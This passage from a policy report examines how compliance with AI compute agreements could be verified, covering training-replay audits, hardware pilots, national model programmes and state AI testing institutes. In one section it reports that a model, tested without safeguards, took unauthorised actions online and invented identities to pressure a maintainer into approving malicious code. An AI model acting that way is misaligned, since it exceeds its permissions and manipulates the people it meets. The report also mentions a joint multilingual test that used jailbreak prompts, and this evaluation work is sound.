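Xia and colleagues instead removed the differences by using settings that make the chip do its arithmetic the same way every time. They fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and replayed 2,100 steps, and the results matched bit for bit. All 29 of their complete audits of an honest run passed. Their work extends exact replay from inference to training, but only for a light form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights, and only when the verifier uses the same type of chip and the same software.

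Exactness also slowed training. A model with 7 billion parameters took 13% to 50% longer to train, depending on the length of the training texts, and nearly all of the slowdown came from the arithmetic settings rather than the record-keeping. An 18-day run would take two to nine days longer, a delay that an operator with a commercial rival would notice.

Exact replay may take fewer resources for inference. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) used ordinary inference software on rented cloud chips, with no special settings. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several generations of NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor, and checked it on a complete pass through a small model. With such a program, a verifier would not need to own or trust the operator's type of chip.

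Liu and Sharma replace most checkpoints with fingerprints to avoid storing the full set. At every training step, their program combines the weights in a fixed way into a much smaller set of numbers, then hashes the result. Any change that leaves the fingerprint the same provably alters many weights at once, so nobody can hide a small, local edit between steps. The program also replays a random 1% of the steps. In tests on a model with 100 million parameters, it detected added, removed or substituted training data with near certainty whenever the amount was likely to corrupt a model. With a model of 2 billion parameters on two H100 chips, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

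Su and colleagues cut storage from about 90 terabytes to under 50 gigabytes, with no loss of detection, by saving checkpoints every 2,000 steps instead of every step. With five checkers each replaying 5% of the intervals between checkpoints, the whole system added 14.3% to the compute. They calculated that figure for a run that trains only 25 million of the model's 4 billion parameters, so it is a poor guide to the compute needed to check a full training run.

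Verifiers might also save work by checking the odd-looking parts of a record first. Xia and colleagues ranked steps by sudden changes in the model's error and by the size of each update, then sampled mostly from the top of the list. For a falsified learning rate (the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights), this cut audit time by 49% in one case and 67% in another. For skipped updates, the ranking missed every false step, and the audit took 38% longer than with random sampling. The team chose the sample sizes knowing which steps were false, so a real verifier should expect to save less.

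Nguyen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on very small networks, with between 100,000 and 500,000 parameters. Their verifier trains a reference model, compares its statistics with those in the submitted record, and then replays a few segments. Across 2,700 runs, its F1 score ranged from 0.91 to 0.98, depending on the type of network. (F1 combines the share of cheats caught with the share of accusations that were correct, and 1 is perfect.) It rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs. None of the statistical tests could distinguish a fabricated record from an honest one, and replay accounted for most of the detection. Checking a run took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as retraining the model, mainly because of the reference model, so using this method on a frontier run would require a cluster as large as the operator's.

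These results slightly weaken the case for model-building experience. That experience should help most with tasks like judging whether a training history looks plausible, but in both experiments, checking whether a record looked unusual was less reliable than recomputation. However, simple statistics on small models are a poor substitute for the judgment of an engineer who has spent months watching large runs, and nobody has compared the two.

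None of the four systems is ready for use against a government. Liu and Sharma run their replays on the trainer's own machines, under a program they assume the trainer cannot alter or imitate. Su and colleagues rely on a checking committee with an honest majority and on a cash deposit that a dishonest provider would lose. Xia and colleagues' system lets the auditor see the training data and the weights. The experiments are also very small. Liu and Sharma timed their 2-billion-parameter model over 100 million tokens, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly one five-millionth of the compute in the 70-billion-parameter example used earlier.

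### Pilots on real servers

Amodo is one of two companies putting verification equipment into working clusters. It is building a replay pilot in Sheffield on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. Network taps record the traffic, and a method called DiFR checks it by recomputation. The pilot covers inference rather than training. Taps are a sensible place to start because, as Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, engineers can add them to existing data centres without changing the chips. Amodo's engineers are also working on power analysis and on ways to prove that a chip's memory has been wiped.

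Amodo built the cluster itself. In August 2026, Amodo's head, Tom Milton, was still proposing that the UK AI Security Institute review the pilot and perhaps test whether the system could be fooled, so outsiders had yet to carry out the main test.

Lucid Computing, a startup, has centred its project on having outsiders attack its system. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes 16 H100 chips in two servers at an unnamed research institute. The institute receives government funding and runs the cluster for domestic users. It also controls the red team, which tries to defeat the system. Amodo describes the red team as government-funded too. Lucid does not see the test plan in advance, and the two sides agree before testing on how to publish the results, including failures.

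Lucid Computing's testbed will check where the chips are, what work they do and which model they have loaded. Its targets include detecting any unauthorised move of the chips and estimating compute from power use to within 10%. An estimate that accurate would be useful for spotting a large undeclared run, but 10% of an 18-day run is nearly two days of the whole cluster's time. Lucid allows 18 months for the project. The company says that it has no solution yet for scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips, that it cannot detect undeclared chips, and that a treaty should not rely on this system.

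Both pilots are meant to fill a gap that Amodo has identified in its own assessments of the field. According to Lucid's summary of those assessments, replay algorithms have progressed significantly, but the security of replay servers, physical site protection and assurance that taps are properly installed are all behind schedule. Red-teaming of replay has not begun. Hardware engineers and security specialists would have to do most of this work, and training another language model would contribute little to it.

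### Who built the tools

The table lists where the builders work and the largest model they trained or adapted for each project. It doesn't cover their earlier jobs, where some may have trained larger models. Sharma, for instance, was a senior researcher at Microsoft.

| Tool | Builders | Professional background | Largest model trained or adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power tracker | Kimpson and colleagues | Mathematics at Melbourne, engineering science at Oxford, and an AI security research programme | 30 million parameters, from scratch |
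| Training Witnesses | Liu and Sharma | Machine learning research at Stanford, New York University and Microsoft | 2 billion, from scratch, in short runs |
| OVIG | Su and colleagues | University research in Guangzhou, Princeton and Illinois | 4 billion, fine-tuned in part |
| ReplayAudit | Xia and colleagues | Electronics and information engineering at Shenzhen University | 14 billion, fine-tuned in part |
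| SciCheck | Nguyen and colleagues | Computer science at Gonzaga and Boise State | 500,000, from scratch |
| Exact inference replay | Cankaya | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | None; ran existing models |
| Replay pilot | Amodo | Hardware engineering firm | None reported |
| European testbed | Lucid Computing | Verification startup, with a research institute as host and attacker | None reported |

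No team trained a large model from scratch to design its tool. The signal processing behind the power tracker came partly from astronomy, where Kimpson had already published. Baker had led the work on *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, so the team also knew what a treaty verifier would need. The replay teams understood training well, but they gained or demonstrated that understanding on small models and on open ones such as Qwen and Llama. They needed someone to have trained those open models, but it didn't have to be their own government.

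This evidence is about designing prototypes and may not apply to tools that must work on 10,000 chips. Problems that never appear on two chips could well appear on 10,000, and people who have run clusters of that size would recognise them sooner.

The field is small enough that a few recruits could change it. In August 2026, Milton estimated that it had about 15 full-time engineers worldwide and that total spending to date was under £15 million, perhaps as little as £5 million. Milton also counted fewer than a dozen projects, fewer than three of which employed more than five full-time staff. Milton argues for public funding, and low figures help that case.

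Other counts are higher, mainly because they include people who work on the subject part of the time. About 40 people attended what Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, calls the first AI treaty verification workshop of its kind. The research organisation FAR.AI reports in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) that over 100 researchers and engineers came to a broader event in San Francisco in May. They worked in machine learning, cryptography, computer systems and hardware security, according to the event's page, *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026). Milton's figure probably also leaves out the four replay teams, whose papers have 14 authors in total and who were not working on treaties. A state looking for designers could recruit from this wider group.

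### What national programmes could supply

The experiments suggest that national model programmes can also offer data and places to test. Kimpson and colleagues needed a power record of many chips training together, measured outside the servers, but could not get one. A programme that trains its own model on thousands of chips could produce such a record by fitting a meter to its supply cable. The record would be most useful with a log of when the run slowed down, failed or restarted, and with a matching record of the same building running inference, since the false-alarm rate depends on that.

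Public laboratories can do part of this work without building an AI model. At the National Laboratory of the Rockies in the United States, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) measured the power use of H100 chips ten times a second during training, fine-tuning and inference, and published the results in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*. The largest jobs used 16 servers, including one that fine-tuned a language model with 70 billion parameters. The study was meant to help planners size power supplies for data centres, but verification researchers can use the same data. The data are less useful for verification because the readings come from software inside the servers, with an error of about 5% for the chips, and the figures for a whole building are estimated with a model rather than metered.

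To decide how much difference to tolerate when replaying large runs, researchers would need the same stretch of training repeated several times across thousands of chips, with the differences between the results recorded. If a programme had divided its run into 10,000 intervals, repeating 50 of them four times each would take about 2% of the original compute. Published logs of how efficiently the chips ran would also help a verifier judge whether an operator's declared efficiency is believable.

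Test clusters are also in short supply. Milton suggests using Isambard, a national AI computer in Britain, and the data centres planned for the government's AI Growth Zones. A supercomputing centre could host such trials even if nobody there was training a national model, as Lucid's arrangement with its institute shows. But a national programme has long, genuine training runs to test against, which are hard to imitate on a borrowed server rack. The programme would need to control the building or have the owner's permission to install equipment, and a programme that rents its computing from a commercial cloud may have neither.

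Data is also easier to share than tacit knowledge. Even if a programme's engineers never speak to a treaty negotiator, its published power traces could help someone in another country design a better check.

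## What national model programmes have learned and written down

Switzerland's Apertus is one of the best-documented national models. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025, along with the training code, intermediate checkpoints, logs and the scripts that assemble the data. The engineers later wrote an unusually frank account of what went wrong. In South Korea, by contrast, the government pays companies to do the training.

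### The size of the runs

The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. The usual formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for this training run. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) estimates 6.74 × 10²⁴, about 7% more, probably because the formula omits the computation used to compare tokens with one another. The difference matters little in a technical report, but an agreement that caps compute would have to specify which calculation to use.

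South Korea launched its national AI model project in June 2025 with five teams, which had to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). By August 2026 three teams remained, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*). SK Telecom describes its two entries in the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Both models use only 33 billion of their parameters per token, which reduces the compute needed.

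| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | NVIDIA chips | Length of main run | Compute by the formula | Who trained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 2,048, later 4,096 GH200 | About 3 months | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Universities and a public supercomputing centre |
| A.X K1 | 519 billion (33 billion active) | About 10 trillion | 1,024, later 1,536 H200 | About 73 days | 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | SK Telecom |
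| A.X K2 | 688 billion (33 billion active) | About 8.2 trillion | 512 B200 | About 70 days | 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | SK Telecom |

Frontier training runs are far larger. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is roughly 75 times the compute of Apertus and 250 to 300 times that of the SK Telecom models. The estimate is more than a year old, and newer runs are probably larger.

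South Korea plans to narrow the gap. Its government has set aside 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips, and the programme should start in March 2027 (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Matching Grok 4's training compute in 90 days would require each chip to sustain about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 20 times the rate of the chips used to train Apertus. Newer hardware and lower-precision arithmetic might provide much of that increase, but the leading companies will be buying the same hardware.

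### Where the chip time went

Judging by the Swiss figures, accounting for all of a cluster's chip time would be difficult even with an honest operator. At full scale, each Apertus chip processed 723 tokens a second, so 4,096 of them could process 15 trillion tokens in 59 days. Yet Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that repeating the run would realistically take about 90 days, allowing for overheads. In the extra month, the same cluster at full speed could do another 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than either SK Telecom model needed. An inspector who had never seen a large run might reasonably suspect that the operator had used the month to train a second model.

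The chips' low efficiency might also look suspicious. By the team's own compute estimate, each chip sustained about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly a third of its theoretical speed, whereas about 50% is common in training elsewhere.

The explanation lies mostly in ordinary computing faults. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, describe dozens of small battles with the supercomputer's software, network and storage:

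- A flaw in the Linux operating system crashed servers during long jobs. Developers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest version that the centre had validated for its machine still contained it.
- A feature of the chips' driver software, meant to move data to faster memory, flooded some processor cores with interruptions.
- Urgent control messages on the network got stuck behind ordinary traffic.
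- Other people's work on the same supercomputer slowed the shared storage, until the team moved the training data to solid-state drives.

A storm also interrupted the cooling system, which draws water from a lake.

Engineers who have dealt with such faults can judge an operator's excuses, because they know which log would confirm a storage problem and roughly how long a repair should take. They also know what a normal training run looks like. After the repairs, Apertus's training speed still dipped at predictable moments, when the software cleared unused memory or saved a checkpoint, so a record from the same software without those dips would be odd.

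CSCS staff had some of this skill before they trained anything on this scale, because they already ran one of the world's most powerful supercomputers and knew Linux, storage and networks. This suggests that verifiers could come from supercomputing. But Coles and colleagues found that months of continuous training exposed weaknesses that synthetic tests rarely uncover, and they conclude that the project strengthened the centre's expertise. A supercomputing engineer would probably start with most of the necessary knowledge and learn the rest by supporting one long training run, without designing a model.

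SK Telecom's experience shows that a published benchmark can mislead. To plan A.X K1, the company assumed that each chip would sustain 3.84 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, based on the efficiency that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had reported. In a test on 512 chips, each chip reached less than 10¹⁴ with the baseline settings. Dividing the work differently among the chips nearly tripled the speed, and further changes brought it to about 3 × 10¹⁴, a fifth below the plan. The company blamed the network in its managed cloud environment and added 512 chips to stay on schedule. A verifier who trusted DeepSeek's figure could have wrongly accused SK Telecom of hiding a fifth of its compute.

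A different complication with A.X K2 is that SK Telecom's software discarded intermediate results to save memory and recalculated them when needed. This repeats the forward pass, so the chips do about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. A verifier who inferred operations from power use could find a third more work than the formula predicts, even with no extra training.

### Honest runs that break the usual patterns

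Several proposed checks look for departures from the way training normally goes. The national programmes' records contain quite a few innocent ones.

Near the end of training, engineers usually lower the learning rate, which makes the model's error fall faster for a while. This happened with the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, but the error of the 70-billion-parameter model kept falling at much the same pace. The team suspects that the larger model's learning rate had been too low all along, but is not sure. If the people who trained a model cannot fully explain its error curve, an inspector should be slow to treat an odd curve as evidence of cheating.

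The team also tried storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16. Training went about 26% faster, but the error rose sharply after roughly 300 billion tokens (about 2% of the full run), so the engineers went back to the earlier settings. The operator would need to keep a record of abandoned work like this, because the training that produced the finished model would not account for the chip time it used. The team also extended the run from a planned 9 trillion tokens to 15 trillion, so a declaration of compute made at the start would have been far too low.

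Apertus could also give a weak signal on a test for memorized training data. To keep the model from reproducing copyrighted or private text, the developers left 2% of tokens out of the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. This makes the model much less likely to repeat passages word for word. A verifier could probably still measure whether the model predicts recent training data unusually well, but would have to find out how much the method weakens that effect.

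The Korean models raise a problem for replay. SK Telecom made its released base model by averaging the last six checkpoints, counting the later ones more heavily, so no training step produced the released weights. A verifier who allowed only the standard update rule would reject an accurate training record, although one who knew about the averaging could easily recompute it.

According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), Upstage took the starting values for about 2.3% of the new model's parameters from its previous model. That would break a rule requiring random starting weights. It is also unclear whether a compute cap should include some of the compute used to train the older model.

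These examples are useful to people designing checks, and they are free to read. A state can learn from them, without training its own model, that others average their checkpoints. Building a model might still help a state handle cases that nobody has written up and judge how much weight to give an anomaly when several occur together.

### Replaying the run and documenting the data

The Apertus engineers used a simple form of replay. When the 70-billion-parameter model returned an error value that was not a number, they suspected a hardware failure and reran that stretch of training from an earlier checkpoint. Training then continued normally. The same reasoning is useful to a verifier, because a bad result that disappears on a second run points to a faulty machine, while one that recurs points to the code or data.

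The team saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full speed, for a total of roughly 4,400 over some 1.1 million steps. Keeping them all would take more than 4,000 terabytes, and CSCS has a shared disk store of 100,000 terabytes. Storage alone would therefore not rule out random replay for a run of this size.

Reproducing the original conditions would be harder. The engineers doubled the number of chips partway through and changed several pieces of software. For a while they ran a custom package with a repaired version of NVIDIA's compiler, because the standard one crashed so often that large jobs almost never started. A verifier replaying an early part of the run might need those older packages, the same type of chip and a record of how the engineers had divided the work. Apertus ran inside containers, which bundle a program with most of the software it depends on,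 so keeping the old containers would preserve part of the original setup. But the driver and the operating system sit outside the container, and the engineers patched those too.

A second exercise came closer to checking someone else's work. To compare their design with OLMo 2, an open American model, the Swiss researchers ran OLMo 2's data-loading software and saved the exact sequences of tokens used in its first 20,000 training steps. They then trained their own design on the same data. They used public code and worked with models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. This method recovers the inputs of another team's training run, which is half of what replay requires.

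Data records also allow a quick check on the declared number of tokens. Apertus has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, too many to number with two bytes. At four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens would take up 60 terabytes. Coles and colleagues report about 63 terabytes on disk, in some 2,800 files, which is close to that estimate. The public scripts let outsiders see which sources the team chose and what it filtered out.

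SK Telecom documents the training data for A.X K2 well enough for a reader to understand the mixture. The company started from a pool of about 16.2 trillion tokens and lists how much English and Korean web text it used in each main training stage. These totals would not let anyone reconstruct the order of the training data. A verifier would need the files themselves or a secure place to inspect them, especially because the Korean text came from the company's own crawl.

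### What documents fail to pass on

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi examined a much older case of technical knowledge that is hard to write down. They interviewed designers at American weapons laboratories, who used computer programs to simulate explosions. The programs were approximations, and designers needed judgment to know when to trust them. New designers acquired that judgment over years, by working beside older colleagues and comparing predictions with test explosions. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if design and testing stopped for long enough, the knowledge would die with the people who had it, and a later generation would have to partly reinvent the bomb even with the documents in front of it.

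They found support in the early weapons programmes. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, yet both took longer than the original American project. This evidence is only suggestive, because both countries also had to build an industry to produce the plutonium.

SK Telecom's planning error seems to be a weak modern example of missing skill. The company started at about a quarter of the speed it expected, even though DeepSeek had published its methods and much of its software, but the main obstacle seems to have been a different network. SK Telecom's engineers recovered most of the speed through measurement and adjustment.

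Lost knowledge is easier to rebuild in AI training than in nuclear weapons design. Bomb designers could learn from only a limited number of tests, and none after a test ban, whereas anyone with a cluster can run published training code and see within minutes whether it works. Mistakes waste a lot of computing time at full scale but little on a few chips, so a competent team can recover much of what was lost by trial and error. More of the knowledge is also published. The Apertus team has released its code, and the CSCS engineers have documented many of the faults that the code would not reveal, along with the software versions that fixed them.

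The skill that remains tacit is probably diagnosis. When training suddenly slowed, the Swiss engineers had to decide quickly which of many possible causes to rule out first, and they often still had to collect the data. CSCS is now trying to build some of this expertise into tools. One gives a simple score for how fully a program is using the chips, and others test servers before a job starts or gather readings on temperature, network traffic and training speed in one place. A verifier could use tools like these without having trained a model. They would be less reliable against an operator who had studied them, because CSCS designed them to find faults, not to detect deliberate deception.

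### Adapting an imported model

In the United Arab Emirates, the Technology Innovation Institute trained its Falcon models from scratch, whereas K2 Think (2025) started from Qwen2.5, a Chinese open model with 32 billion parameters. Training an existing 70-billion-parameter model on another 10 billion tokens would take about 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used for the Apertus run. This would take about two days on 64 chips.

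A team can learn a lot about data and model behaviour this way, but much less about large clusters. One fault that the Swiss engineers met shows why. Their reinforcement learning software assigned communication ports at random, and two programs on the same server occasionally picked the same one. The chance of a clash was about 0.6% on a small scale, but about 78% on 256 servers. That is roughly what one would expect if every server ran the same small risk independently:

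1 − 0.994²⁵⁶ ≈ 79%

On eight servers, the same calculation gives about 5%. A small team would see an occasional failed start, try again and perhaps never look for the cause.

The fault arose after the main training, at a stage that a team adapting a foreign model would also go through. A state could therefore learn about such problems by adapting an imported model on thousands of chips. Engineers learn about large clusters by running large, long jobs, and training from scratch is valuable to a future verifier mainly because it usually requires such a job.

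The same reasoning limits what engineers can learn from Apertus about frontier training. Hernández-Cano and colleagues expected a failure every few hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster that fails every four hours with 4,096 chips would fail about every ten minutes with 100,000. Saving every 24 minutes would no longer work, because most intervals between checkpoints would end in a failure. Operators of that size have to save more often or replace broken servers without stopping the run, so their records will differ from the Swiss ones. An engineer from Apertus would understand the problem but might misjudge what is normal for a cluster that large.

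### Who ended up with the knowledge

In Switzerland, public employees hold much of the knowledge. EPFL's *Apertus* credits researchers, engineers and students from several institutions, and CSCS gave more than 10 million chip-hours to Apertus and related models. The engineering account has 23 authors, including one from NVIDIA and three from HPE, which built the supercomputer. Both suppliers helped find faults deep in the network and driver software, which a customer may lack the information to fix alone. A state that wanted to verify clusters independently of American suppliers would still have this gap in its knowledge after training its own model.

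South Korea's government has gained models more than expertise, because it provides the chips while company engineers do the training. At Upstage, a contractor even helps handle hardware failures. Lablup's software moves work from broken servers to healthy ones as the cluster grows from 60 to 120 servers, according to 김 (2026), in *[AI리더스] 래블업, 업스테이지 '솔라' 규모 확대 뒷받침…"비결은 복구 자동화"*. Few civil servants are likely to learn much about diagnosing a training run from this arrangement. The government could hire the engineers later, but it would then be recruiting from industry, as the rival claim recommends.

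Building a national model is also an expensive way to get a verification team. Renting the chips for each remaining Korean team would cost about 40 billion won for six months, an official told 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. That is around $30 million, more than twice the cost of the British verification project that Milton proposed. South Korea also gets a language model for that money, and the verification knowledge would be a by-product.

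None of these programmes seems to have had staff working on verifying AI agreements, although a search through individual careers might find someone. The published accounts of Apertus and the SK Telecom models deal with training, and CSCS plans to use what it learned to give researchers a better service. Apertus did include people used to thinking like attackers, such as Michael Aerni and Florian Tramèr, who had earlier shown how tests of privacy protections in machine learning can mislead. They brought that skill from university security research.

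The gap with the frontier may also widen, because the Swiss programme is not trying to close it. CSCS (2026) describes Apertus 1.5, released in July, as an improvement on the first version rather than an entirely new model, and one of the project's leaders says it does not aim to compete with private companies' frontier models. Ibrahim (2026) counts more than four million downloads but finds weaknesses on key tasks. Regular updates will keep a team together and its skills current, which is useful for a country that might one day need inspectors, but they will not give that team experience of a cluster with 100,000 chips.

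## How state AI testing institutes obtained their expertise

In 2023, governments began setting up institutes to test AI models. Only some of these institutes are in countries with national models, which allows a rough comparison. The largest is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The UK trains no frontier model, and AISI got much of its expertise by hiring people from AI companies and universities.

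### How Britain staffed its institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff, with experience at companies, universities and nonprofits. They have priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. *Director AISI*, a job advertisement the institute published in June 2026, puts the total staff at about 200. Milton estimates that there are 15 full-time verification engineers worldwide, less than a sixth of AISI's technical staff. The £10 million verification project that Milton proposed would cost about 15% of AISI's annual budget.

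Several of the institute's early leaders came from the companies it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until recently, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, its first chief scientist, writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he had led one research team at OpenAI and another at DeepMind. Others came from the University of Oxford and from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

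In an interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Irving gave an example of what he had learned from training models. In about 2022, his colleagues at DeepMind had a model called Sparrow that was fairly good at avoiding racist answers to factual questions. After they trained it on some poetry, it was quite willing to write racist poems. Irving had already disagreed with Dario Amodei, when both were at OpenAI, about whether good behaviour carries over to new situations, and he attributes some of his distrust of such generalisation to his experience of training models. That distrust is useful in someone who designs tests, but it would not help much in deciding whether a month of missing chip time was caused by a storage fault or a secret training run.

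Britain got this experience without training a large model, because OpenAI and DeepMind had already paid for it.

The companies also pay better than the institute, so it has to attract people in other ways. Irving told Reed that government offered him three things the companies could not: closeness to national security, closeness to policy, and a hearing from other governments. AISI could take its own research to a foreign government together with work by independent evaluators, and officials there gave the combination more attention than they would have given the evaluators alone. Irving thinks many safety researchers should leave the companies for government, because one more researcher adds little to a large company team. A verification team could probably recruit with the same arguments.

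### The leadership since August 2026

Irving has left to co-found Resolution, a nonprofit that researches AI alignment. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, went back to GCHQ in August 2026. Henry de Zoete is the new director and Nate Burnikell is chief strategy officer (UK Tech News, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026). Both signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) at the end of November. Leung became vice-chair in September (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

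Both new directors built their reputations outside AI developers. De Zoete founded a technology company and later advised the prime minister on AI. The Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* credits him with setting up the institute. Burnikell is a career civil servant, but he previously led AISI's technical research and evaluation teams, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*.

An institute with 100 technical staff can carry on after losing its chief scientist, but a verification team of ten might struggle after a similar loss, particularly if only one or two of its members had ever run a large training job. Relying on hired experts carries this risk, but engineers can also leave a national model programme, and they tend to have attractive offers from the same AI companies.

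### Access that others can withdraw

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute is not a regulator and that companies share information with it voluntarily.

Voluntary access can be extensive. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which AISI ran Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, without its safeguards against hacking and with deliberate internet access. The model took several unauthorised actions online. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to an account of the worst of these, in which the model invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. Few companies would let an outsider run a model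 under those conditions unless they trusted the outsider's competence.

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation "Because they're American companies". According to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), the White House also wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts this episode as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

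The White House reversed its request in October (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the interruption lasted 17 days and warns that AISI can no longer take early access for granted. AISI's staff kept their expertise during those 17 days but could not apply it to the newest models.

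Models with public weights avoid this problem because anyone with enough chips can run them. In 2026 the AI Security Institute compared the hacking skills of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of closed models. The open-weight models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

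A state with its own model can test it at any stage of training, and no foreign government can prevent this. Testers could practise on the model and check whether their methods detect known flaws. But most of the models an agreement would cover are in other people's data centres, and practising on a domestic model does not give testers access to them.

### Institutes in four other countries

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement science. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Its first head of AI safety had worked at OpenAI. The institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 for access to new models, and in 2025 it published tests of DeepSeek models, whose weights it could download. The United States does not need a national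 model programme to produce experienced engineers, because its companies employ more of them than any other country's.

Australia's institute began only in 2026 and has so far relied partly on Britain's. Under the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, signed in May 2026, the two share research findings and evaluation methods, and may exchange staff. Secondments are probably the easiest way to pass on tacit knowledge. The Lowy Institute found no link between the Australian institute and the office that handles nuclear and chemical verification, so the Australian institute would still have to build one.

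South Korea and Singapore both have national models, but neither country's testing institute grew out of its model programme. South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 inside a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications, led by a professor of information security. The government launched its national model project about seven months later, so the project cannot have supplied the founding staff. Singapore's institute developed from the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which opened in 2022, the year before the government announced funding for a national language model. Engineers from either model programme may have joined the institutes since.

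| Institute | Size or funding | Where its expertise came from | Models it has tested | National model programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About 200 staff, over 100 of them technical; £66 million a year | AI companies, universities, intelligence | Unreleased closed models and open ones | No frontier model |
| US CAISI | $10 million from Congress in 2024 | Measurement science, AI companies | Unreleased closed models and open ones | No; private companies lead the field |
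| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million announced in 2025 | Government, with help from Britain | Australian officials joined a test of open models before it opened | No |
| South Korean AI Safety Institute | About 30 staff planned at launch | State research institute, universities | Open models, in a joint test | Yes |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | S$50 million announced in 2022 for its host centre | University research | Open models, in a joint test | Yes |

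The sums are hard to compare because they cover different years and different things, and several are announced funding rather than actual spending. But Britain's institute is clearly far larger than the others.

Irving advises newer institutes to do enough research of their own to build technical skill, but not to try to evaluate every risk as AISI does. He would rather they pooled their evidence. A small state might do the same for verification by specialising in one check, such as sealing a network tap, and relying on partners for the rest.

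### A joint test in ten languages

The institutes have tried working together through a network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In 2025 Singapore led a joint test of whether the safeguards of two open-weight models held up in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, Kenya, France, the United Kingdom and the European Union also took part.

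The partners translated more than 6,000 prompts designed to elicit private information, copyrighted material, or help with violent and non-violent crime. Some used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. Both another language model and people who spoke the language then judged the answers.

The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the differences depended on the type of harm. The automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers about some answers, and its reliability varied by language. The partners concluded that reviewers needed clearer instructions and that translators had to adapt prompts to the local culture, not just translate the words.

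The participants in this exercise had trouble agreeing on what counted as an acceptable answer, even though every partner could inspect the models and no one was accused of anything. Inspectors who replay a training run would face a similar problem in deciding how closely the results must match. They would need to agree on that tolerance in advance, because after a failed match each side would have an obvious reason to prefer a different number.

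National model programmes may well help with this kind of test. A team that has collected and cleaned Malay or Korean text knows where a translation will sound wrong and who can judge the answers. That knowledge would probably not help anyone inspect a computing cluster.

### Testing a model and checking a cluster

Nearly all of these institutes' published work is about how finished models behave. Verifying an agreement that capped training compute would require evidence of how chips were used, and a model's behaviour is poor evidence of that.

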